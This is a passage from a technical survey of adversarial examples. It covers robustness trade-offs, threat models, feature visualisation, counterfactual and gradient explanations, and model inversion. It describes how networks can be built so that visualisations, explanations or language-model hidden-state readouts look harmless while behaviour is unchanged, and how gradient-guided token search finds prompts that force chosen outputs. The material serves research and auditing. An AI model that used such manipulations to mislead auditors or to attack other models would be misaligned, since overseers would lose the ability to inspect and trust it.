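Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network by changing either pixels or latent codes. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned decoders imitated real errors less well. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new inputs from the same distribution.

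If so, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy, and it did. The gain was largest with few training images on FONTS, where the attack could use the true drawing program. With learned decoders, the gain was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers recovered it by replacing the decoder with a search for the most damaging combination of shift, shear, scale and rotation. This worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

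The success of ordinary PGD attacks, by contrast, hardly depended on test error unless the network had trained on such attacks. This could be a ceiling effect, since changes of up to 0.3 per pixel are enough to fool most undefended networks on simple greyscale images. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they also measured the average size of the changes on CelebA.

Ordinary adversarial training raised the test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the attacks leaving the data manifold, which forces the network to learn noise patterns on top of the original task. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network could still match the accuracy of a normally trained one, but it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much training data.

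### Is a loss of accuracy inevitable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some distributions, robustness lowers accuracy no matter how much data the model is trained on. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ is large, each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting $y$, but the sign of their average matches $y$ more than 99% of the time.

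An attacker who shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ gives them exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The strong feature still matches the original label in 95% of cases. The attacked input then looks just like a real member of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such members make up 5% of their class, and a very accurate classifier has to get most of them right, so it must get most of the attacked inputs wrong. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

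$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. With 3,072 weak features, the attack shifts each by about a ninth of its standard deviation.

Stutz and colleagues object that this attacker changes the true label. Their definition requires the original label to remain the most probable one, and here it usually does not. The strong feature gives odds of 19 to 1 for the original label, but the weak features typically give odds of $e^{18}$ to 1 for the other, so the combined odds are more than three million to one against the original. The attacked input is still within the data distribution, and a classifier that changes its answer is usually right.

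Whether this objection succeeds depends on who decides the true label. Suppose the strong feature is the visible shape of a cat and the weak ones are faint textures. People would judge by the shape and still call the picture a cat. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may outscore people on some benchmarks because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, training a network to ignore those features would lower its accuracy, however the label is defined in theory.

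In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether an image classifier can be both accurate and robust. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance between each image and the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.21, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, then any point within $r$ of a real image is at least as close to that image's class as to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore perfectly accurate, and no attack smaller than $r$ can fool it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

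Yang and colleagues' measurement cannot establish that, because samples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. Among 50,000 samples with 3,072 weak features each, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, while the attack moves each feature by only 0.11. Yet no classifier for that distribution is both very accurate and robust. In high dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole distributions, while they measured only samples.

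Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of distributions. Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can reach 100% ordinary accuracy on all of them. But the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

Real networks do lose accuracy when trained adversarially. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 93.8% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 83.5% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and such a large gap between training and test accuracy suggests overfitting, which fits Stutz and colleagues' finding about the amount of data. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during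 training, helped on SVHN. When added to TRADES, it raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

Progress on larger datasets has been slower. *Generalist++* (2025) combines ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, it reached 65.5% ordinary accuracy, compared with 64.0% for standard adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher. The same network reaches about 76% with ordinary training, so most of the lost accuracy has not been recovered. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the trade-off between accuracy and robustness among the fundamental limits of robust training. Better training can recover part of the lost accuracy, but nobody has shown that it can recover all of it on photographs.

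### Does one kind of robustness carry over to the other?

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on photographs with a manifold they knew exactly. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that makes detailed images, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They then replaced each of about 77,000 photographs with the closest image they could get the GAN to generate, so that every training and test image lay on the GAN's manifold. Besides the two separate objectives, they tried a joint one that adds the two inner maxima together:

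$$\min_w \sum_n \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(g(z_n) + \delta;\, w),\, y_n\big) + \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(g(z_n + \zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big) \Big]$$

Xiao and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with a generative model that only approximates the data. (The ImageNet results in their paper largely repeat Lin and colleagues' numbers, so they are not a separate confirmation.)

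| Images | Training | No attack | PGD | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN versions of ImageNet photographs | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | On PGD examples | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| | On latent examples | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| | On both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | On PGD examples | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| | On latent examples | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
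| | On both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Each kind of training protected the network almost exclusively against its own kind of attack. Joint training kept nearly all the robustness to PGD and most or all of the robustness to latent attacks. On the GAN's images, it also beat ordinary adversarial training by about ten percentage points against an $L_2$ attack and simulated fog, which neither network had trained on.

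The effect of latent training on ordinary accuracy depended on the generator. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the GAN's images but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10. In the GAN case, the training examples came from the same generator as the test images, which is the best possible match.

A good match is easier to achieve when the task is to recognise a generator's own output. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, adjusted the starting noise of the image generator Stable Diffusion until a detector of AI-generated images classified the result as a real photograph, often within about ten steps. These adjustments cannot change the true label, because everything the generator produces is AI-generated. Adding 6,000 such images to a detector's training data made it significantly better at recognising images from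 generators it had not trained on. The researchers argue that pixel attacks are less suitable for this training, because they add patterns that the generator cannot produce and that can hide the traces a detector should learn.

Robustness to small pixel changes also carries over poorly to other realistic changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models on attacks that did not use gradients, such as masks, moved objects and changes of style. Adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50s with structural changes but not with changes in colour. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the attacks' success rate by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data by 3.2%. Collins and colleagues note that common defences also fail on natural errors, which are real images that a classifier gets wrong. These errors often come from misleading context,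 as when a classifier that associates sharks with water fails on a shark lying on sand. Adversarial training with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel does not add such cases to the training data, because changes that small cannot replace the sea with a beach.

### What should a robustness test include?

Since the kinds of robustness are largely separate, a tester has to decide which inputs matter. In security, that decision is part of the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted attackers by which inputs they can submit and looked for a plausible case of each in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018).

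| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a camera and the guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam or malware |
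| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The argument for including improbable inputs is that attackers don't draw from the data distribution. Someone holding a stolen phone can show it a printed pattern that no camera would see in normal use, and the pattern's improbability doesn't protect the phone's owner. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, makes this argument in a section where he departs from his co-authors. The fast gradient sign method reaches a set of inputs with zero volume, yet it almost always finds an error in most undefended models. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A test restricted to realistic inputs would leave out the errors that are easiest to find. Filtering out improbable inputs doesn't make them safe to ignore, because attackers have repeatedly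 bypassed detection and purification.

This argument does not justify testing only small changes, as most studies do. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they let the attack change background pixels freely, which left the digit easy to read, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

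Adversarial training can also put other models at risk. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples generated using adversarially trained models fool other models more often than those generated using standard models. An attacker could therefore use one company's published robust model to attack another company's model.

The reliability argument begins with how rare attackers are in most uses. A car passes a great many ordinary street signs for every one that somebody has tampered with, as Yang and colleagues note. On their CIFAR-10 figures, adversarial training adds about 10.3 errors per 100 ordinary images and prevents 43.5 per 100 attacked ones. If attackers supply a share $a$ of the inputs, and an error under attack costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary error, adversarial training is worthwhile when

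$$43.5\,c\,a > 10.3\,(1 - a)$$

If mistakes on clean and adversarial inputs are equally harmful, attackers would have to supply more than 19% of all inputs for adversarial training to be worthwhile. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, where the threshold was 7.1%. Attackers will never supply close to either share of the inputs to a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, so its users would only notice that it had become worse.

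The extra errors can help an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Based on the same CIFAR-10 figures, the attack takes about 16 attempts on average against the ordinary network and 6 against the adversarially trained one.

If a successful attack is very harmful, with $c$ at 100, for example, the threshold falls from 19% to about 0.24%. The share $a$ can also rise after launch, since attackers will come back to a system that they can fool reliably. An estimate based on the attacks seen before launch could therefore be far too low.

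Phone unlocking, like any system that acts on what an outsider submits without a person checking it, therefore needs tests with no realism constraint. Spam and malware filters need tests with any input that still delivers its payload, however strange. Content filters need tests with large, visible changes such as cropping and added borders. The guarded entrance is also a security problem, but realistic inputs are the right test there because the guards would stop anyone whose disguise looked wrong.

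Realistic inputs are also the right test where nobody has a motive or an opportunity to tamper, as with many medical scanners, factory cameras and wildlife surveys. These systems should be trained and tested on the changes they will meet in use. Robey describes robust training that replaces norm-bounded changes with learned models of natural variation, such as changes in lighting or weather.

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) offer guarantees for this setting. Standard randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added equally to every pixel, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability at least $p_A$, no change with an $L_2$ length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can alter it, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the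 normal distribution function. Niazi and colleagues instead match the noise to how an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the training data differ. The guarantee then covers an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where real images vary most.

At $\sigma = 0.5$, a smile detector for face photographs gave guaranteed correct answers on 92% of 100 test images, compared with 45% for standard smoothing. The comparison is uneven because this $\sigma$ means noise of 0.5 in every pixel for standard smoothing, but half the local natural variation for the new method. The new guarantee also assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed when the image changes, but a system that looked up new neighbours for each image would change that shape. The guarantee covers an ellipsoid of at most 500 dimensions, so it excludes almost every direction an attacker could use. It suits questions such as whether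 a slightly larger lesion on an X-ray would change a diagnosis.

Self-driving cars need both kinds of test. Gilmer and colleagues point out that, attacked or not, a car must also handle ordinary events such as a sign blown over by the wind or a pedestrian wearing a shirt with a road sign on it. Training on faint pixel noise will not prepare the car for a missing sign.

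## What do optimised inputs reveal about a model?

Researchers also optimise inputs to learn how a network works. In feature visualisation, they search for an image that strongly activates one part of a network, such as a single unit or the output for a class. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the purpose as finding out what a network, or part of it, detects.

The simplest way to optimise an input for a unit is to start from noise and follow the gradient of the unit's activation $s(x)$ uphill. This is the unconstrained attack, except that it maximises the unit's activation instead of a wrong class's score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that this method often produces fine, high-frequency patterns like those in adversarial examples.

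As in the sign attack, the cause is that many small weights add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the image that activates it most is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. If most of the weights are small and erratic, that image is mostly noise, even if a few large weights determine nearly all of the unit's response to photographs.

### Making the picture legible

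One remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ might be the total difference between neighbouring pixels. This penalty discourages static and favours smooth areas.

The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes another method, which is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random during the search. Suppose the image contains stripes one pixel wide that match the unit's weights. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps black and white, which reverses the stripes' effect on the unit, so the effect averages to zero over many random shifts. Stripes 25 pixels wide keep over 90% of their effect after the same shift.

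A third method, preconditioning, adjusts the strength of each spatial frequency instead of each pixel. It scales the steps so that a frequency changes quickly only if it varies a lot in real photographs. This works like the ideal generator for the 101-coordinate classifier, which multiplied each step by the covariance of the data. MACO, a later version, fixes every frequency at its usual strength and adjusts only how the waves line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that these methods still produce repetitive patterns on modern networks.

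Searching the latent codes of a generative model produces the most realistic pictures, but Görgün and colleagues point out that it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network being studied and which from the generator.

Simpler remedies that use a penalty $R(x)$ have the same problem to a lesser degree. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the penalty as a crude model of real images, with a density proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. A penalty that favours smoothness will produce a smooth picture whether or not the unit responds to smooth things.

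### Does the picture show the network or the prior?

Görgün and colleagues replaced the generator with real reference images, such as photographs of a class or the patches that excite a unit most. Their method adjusts an image until the distribution of its activations in several layers nearly matches that of the references. This discourages repetition, because real photographs rarely activate a channel everywhere at once. The pictures are much easier to recognise, but the references largely determine what they can show, so the method is unlikely to reveal that a unit also responds strongly to something absent from the references.

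Zhou and colleagues sample instead of optimising. They use a diffusion model as $p(x)$ and aim to draw images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

This distribution is the closest to $p$, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all distributions with the same average activation. The test used 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had found in DINOv3, an image model. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures shared a concept. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model through text prompts. Average activations were similar for all three methods.

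These ratings measure clarity, but a clear picture can still be misleading. In a better test, people would use the pictures to predict which new photographs activate the feature. Researchers could also keep the diffusion model and replace the network with one that has random weights. If the pictures looked just as meaningful, the meaning would come from the diffusion model.

### Pictures that can change while behaviour does not

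In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they treat photographs. One design adds a small classifier that is 99.5% accurate at separating photographs from the images that arise during a visualisation. A modified "feather" unit then passes on the original feather signal for photographs, and the signal of a unit that responds to donuts for anything else. The images in a search that starts from noise never look like photographs, so the search ends at a picture of a donut. Rewiring every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

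A second design, which needs no classifier, adds components that are inactive on natural images but respond to the much higher activations that visualisations produce. With these components added, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few people would tamper with a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by a class's visualisation with those caused by real photographs of that class. They scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the network processed a "cat" visualisation about as differently from a cat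 photograph as it would process a photograph of a pizza.

The researchers conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. A control using line drawings that the network classifies correctly would make the result easier to interpret. If these drawings also scored near 0, the test would partly be measuring style. The test is also less informative for methods that directly optimise the similarity of activations, such as that of Görgün and colleagues.

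Geirhos and colleagues prove, too, that knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum reveals very little about the rest of it. Two pixels are enough to see why. Consider the units

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

with both pixels between 0 and 1. Each unit reaches its maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and its minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. With only the first pixel white, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. The theorems cover general neural networks as well. They rule out a guarantee, though, and a visualisation can still happen to be a good guide to a particular unit. The paper recommends using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

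### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is narrower and describes only what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a bank's algorithm that rejects a loan application. The explanation is that the algorithm would have accepted the applicant with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example for the same system might be an application that falsely lists two extra pets.

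The same objective can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Szegedy and colleagues' attack and a counterfactual search each minimise the distance from the original input plus a penalty for missing the desired output. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and bound the distance between their solutions in other cases.

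Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, argued that a counterfactual should describe a possible world, while adversarial examples often describe impossible ones. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider the two formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning, because people understand a feature such as "salary", while a list of pixel changes explains nothing to them.

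Freiesleben objects that attackers sometimes want realistic inputs too, so plausibility cannot be part of the definition. He proposes that adversarial examples, unlike counterfactuals, must be misclassified. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples. He adds that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input, because any unnecessary change, such as a different gender, would look like a reason for the decision.

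In the 101-coordinate example, plausibility and correct classification coincide. The smallest $L_2$ change that reaches the boundary leaves $s$ at 1.6. The ideal classifier would still put the odds of class A at about 600 to 1 there, so a step just past the boundary gives an adversarial example. It would be useless as an explanation, because most of the change is in the irrelevant coordinates. The density-weighted change brings $s$ almost to 0, where the true class is uncertain, so it gives a reasonable counterfactual. The two searches differ only in how they measure distance.

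### Explanations built from gradients

Many explanation methods skip the search and use the gradient at the original input. They treat each entry as a measure of how much the corresponding pixel or feature matters. For the 101-coordinate classifier, coordinates that carry no information about the class account for 80% of the gradient's squared length.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that such explanations can be almost arbitrary. Suppose the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions in a space with $D$. Near the surface, let $n_i(x)$ measure how far an input has moved off it in the $i$-th perpendicular direction. A new classifier

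$$\tilde{g}(x) = g(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{D-d} v_i \, n_i(x)$$

agrees with $g$ on the surface, where every $n_i$ is zero. But its gradient there gains an extra component $v_i$ in each perpendicular direction, and whoever builds it can choose the $v_i$ freely. The full proof joins these local formulas into one smooth function.

Only the $d$ directions along the surface remain fixed. If the entries of both explanations lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the new explanation can match any target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 20$, this bound is 0.0065.

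Their loan example shows the effect with three numbers. A discriminatory classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. It then adds this term to the score:

$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$$

The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanation suggests that only income and taxes matter.

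For images, Anders and colleagues trained networks to keep their outputs while producing explanations in the shape of the number 42. The outputs stayed nearly the same on test images, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. This can work even if real data don't lie exactly on a surface. In the 101-coordinate example, reversing the sign of any of the 0.2 weights changes the gradient considerably but leaves accuracy exactly the same.

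The proposed remedy is to project the explanation onto the directions along the data surface. In the loan example, this gives both classifiers the same explanation (about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes), so the discrimination is visible again. For images, those directions must be estimated first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10.

### Does alignment with the data make explanations better?

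Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that gradient explanations are more meaningful the more they point along the data manifold. They measured the length of an explanation's on-manifold part as a fraction of its total length, which is the inverse of Shamir and colleagues' length ratio. For one version of MNIST, whose 1,024-pixel images lie on a known 10-dimensional manifold, this fraction is about 0.1 for a random direction.

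Raw gradients scored above chance on all six datasets. Three popular refinements scored higher: multiplying the gradient by the input, averaging it over noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), and averaging it along a path from a blank baseline (Integrated Gradients). In a user study, people found the on-manifold parts of MNIST explanations more structured than the rest. For CIFAR-10, they judged gradients multiplied by the input to highlight the object better than raw gradients did.

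However, a structured appearance is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Bordt and colleagues note that anything projected onto the manifold looks structured, even a random vector. A projected explanation could highlight a plausible part of a digit that the classifier ignores.

The above-chance result for CIFAR-10 also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found less of the gradient in the main image directions than expected by chance. The training images may explain the difference. Bordt and colleagues trained on images that had passed through an autoencoder, which removes fine detail. When Li and colleagues removed fine detail from their training images, their gradients turned towards the main directions. The studies agree that alignment deteriorates as a network fits its labels more closely.

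### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Networks trained to resist attacks often have gradients in which people can see the outline of the object, called perceptually aligned gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains them by comparing a network's sensitivity along the manifold with its sensitivity off it.

Add a small amount of random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel. The output changes by an average squared amount of about $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$, and the off-manifold part of the noise accounts for $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$ of it. The ratio is

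$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A network that ignores off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient along the manifold, and the reverse is also true.

Ordinary robust training treats all directions alike, so it is not obvious why it should favour on-manifold directions. One argument uses a penalty on the squared gradient, which splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part raises the classification loss, because the network needs some of that gradient to tell the classes apart, while shrinking the off-manifold part barely changes the loss. The researchers who made this argument have not proved it for deep networks.

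Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Meanwhile, the gradients became clearer, as measured by their similarity to the score of a diffusion model, a stand-in for human judgement. With still stronger training, the networks also became insensitive along the manifold, accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less clear again.

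Srinivas and colleagues add that the ideal gradient follows only the part of the data that helps predict the label. A classifier of cats and dogs does not need to respond to the background if the background carries no information about the animal. To test this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distraction. A robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this gap was larger than for an ordinary network.

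Unlike projection, which changes only the explanation, robust training changes the network. A clear gradient from a robust network is therefore not evidence about what an ordinary network does with the same image.

### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

Model inversion uses optimised inputs to find out what a network has retained about its training data. An attacker with access to a face-recognition network might try to reconstruct the face of a person the network can identify. Optimising pixels directly works poorly on deep networks, so newer attacks optimise the latent input of a GAN trained on public photographs of other people.

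In this setting, we can tell unusually well whether a picture reflects the model or the prior. The GAN supplies the general appearance of faces but has no label for the person under attack. If the reconstruction resembles that person more than chance would explain, the extra resemblance must have come from the classifier.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the classifier's gradients during such attacks looked like noise. Their alignment with the generator's manifold was only slightly above that of random vectors and stayed low even as the classifier's confidence rose. The attack still works because, like any search over latent codes, it uses only the part of each gradient that corresponds to changes the generator can produce. Averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad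 does, improved the best existing attacks.

The researchers also trained classifiers whose gradients lie closer to the manifold, and these classifiers leaked more about their training data. Networks with interpretable gradients may therefore put the privacy of their training data at greater risk.

### Reading a language model's hidden states

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, extend the argument of Anders and colleagues from images to the inside of language models. A language model processes text as a series of hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one for each piece of text at each layer. The J-lens, a method from earlier in 2026, translates a hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ into scores for words:

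$$U \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right] h_\ell$$

The middle term is the average rate at which the final state $h_L$ changes with the state at layer $\ell$. The model's final step uses the matrix $U$ to convert states into word scores.

The hidden states that occur in practice also lie near a surface with relatively few dimensions, but the derivatives cover every direction. Mackey and colleagues prove that if no single direction runs along the surface nearly everywhere, the average derivative can be changed by any matrix without changing the model's behaviour on states that occur. A small experiment confirmed that the readout can change greatly while the model's outputs stay almost the same, so a readout of this kind cannot certify that a model contains nothing hidden.

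Keeping only the part of each derivative along the surface, the obvious remedy, made the readout substantially worse on the three models tested, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters. Much of the useful information was in the off-surface part. One likely reason is that the parts along the surface differ from state to state and cancel in the average, especially in later layers. Projecting the hidden state itself worked better. For Qwen 2.5, it matched or improved the readout on all six sets of tests, although the results for the other two models were mixed.

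The off-surface part can thus be manipulated, but it is informative in a model where nobody has done so. Mackey and colleagues think it reflects how training shaped the network.

### The case for improbable probes

A network computes an output for every possible input, and its behaviour on improbable inputs is as much a fact about it as its accuracy on photographs. Improbable inputs can also reveal behaviour that real data cannot. In the loan example, real applicants' taxes always match their income, so only an impossible application can expose the bank's manipulation. If the entry for taxes is 0.01 too high, the manipulated classifier's score falls by 10, but the original classifier's score does not change. A drop of 10 is enough to turn a 99% chance of approval into less than 1%.

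The same applies to features that usually occur together. Görgün and colleagues describe how grass can activate parts of a network alongside a bird's beak, because birds often appear on grass. If every photograph of a beak also contained grass, photographs could not show which of the two excites a unit, but an unlikely image, such as a beak on static, could. Nguyen and colleagues' unrecognisable "baseball" similarly showed that red stitching on white was enough for the network to classify an image as a baseball.

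A prior that favours realistic images can hide such findings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may miss evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural. Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples show where a model fails, and that studying these failures improves our understanding of it. Some of the failures will occur on inputs that no dataset contains, because nobody has had a reason to create them.

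An improbable input does not show how often a behaviour occurs in use, or whether it occurs at all. The stitching picture suggests a test on real photographs, which is to remove the stitching from baseballs, add it to other white objects, and check whether the label changes with the stitching. Realistic samples, like the thin 8s from Bayes-TrEx, are closer to the data used in such a test, but they would not have led anyone to the impossible tax return.

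## Does the same problem arise with text?

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An auditor might want to know which prompts lead the model to state a false fact or name a particular person. As with images, the auditor can choose an output and search for an input that produces it. Unless the objective favours realistic text, the search usually ends at a string nobody would write.

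The search works differently because tokens are discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token is a small step away from "dog". Each token $v$ does have an embedding $e_v$, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so the objective has a gradient $g$ with respect to the embedding at each position. But following that gradient leads to a point that matches no token. The gradient is still useful for estimating what would happen if token $v$ replaced the current token $u$:

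$$\text{change in the objective} \approx (e_v - e_u)^\top g$$

This estimate is rough because the gradient describes only small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Searches therefore use the estimate to rank the whole vocabulary, then run the model on the highest-ranked candidates and keep the best. Testing every token at a single position would take 50,000 runs.

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) used a search of this kind to find prompts that would produce chosen outputs. They report that the prompts were "often unnatural or gibberish".

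### Perplexity

Language models assign a probability to each token given the ones before it, as PixelCNN does for pixels. The usual measure of how improbable a text is, its perplexity, comes directly from these probabilities:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

The average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is the cross-entropy in nats per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

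Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The dog barked loudly" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 4,000, about 8. Replacing "loudly" with a token of probability 0.00005 makes the string 10,000 times less probable and raises its perplexity tenfold, to about 80.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) used the open model Pythia-12B to measure the cross-entropy of 12-token passages of real text from the Pile, a large text collection. The average was 3.7, a perplexity of about 40, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The paper treats prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 as reasonably within the distribution.

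These figures show why an unconstrained search ends in gibberish. A 12-token string with a cross-entropy below 6 nats per token has a probability above $e^{-72}$. Probabilities add up to one, so at most $e^{72}$, or about $10^{31}$, strings can be that probable. But there are $50{,}000^{12}$, or about $10^{56}$, strings of 12 tokens. If one in a billion of them produced the output an auditor wanted, there would be about $10^{47}$ solutions, of which at most $10^{31}$ would be fluent.

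Perplexity is easier to use than any comparable measure for images. The same language model can generate good text and compute its probability, while researchers working with images have to choose between the two abilities. Tokens are also discrete, so the model assigns them probabilities rather than densities, which avoids the problem of fitting a density to data on a thin surface. Text also has nothing like the camera noise that accounts for much of an image's likelihood.

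### When perplexity misleads

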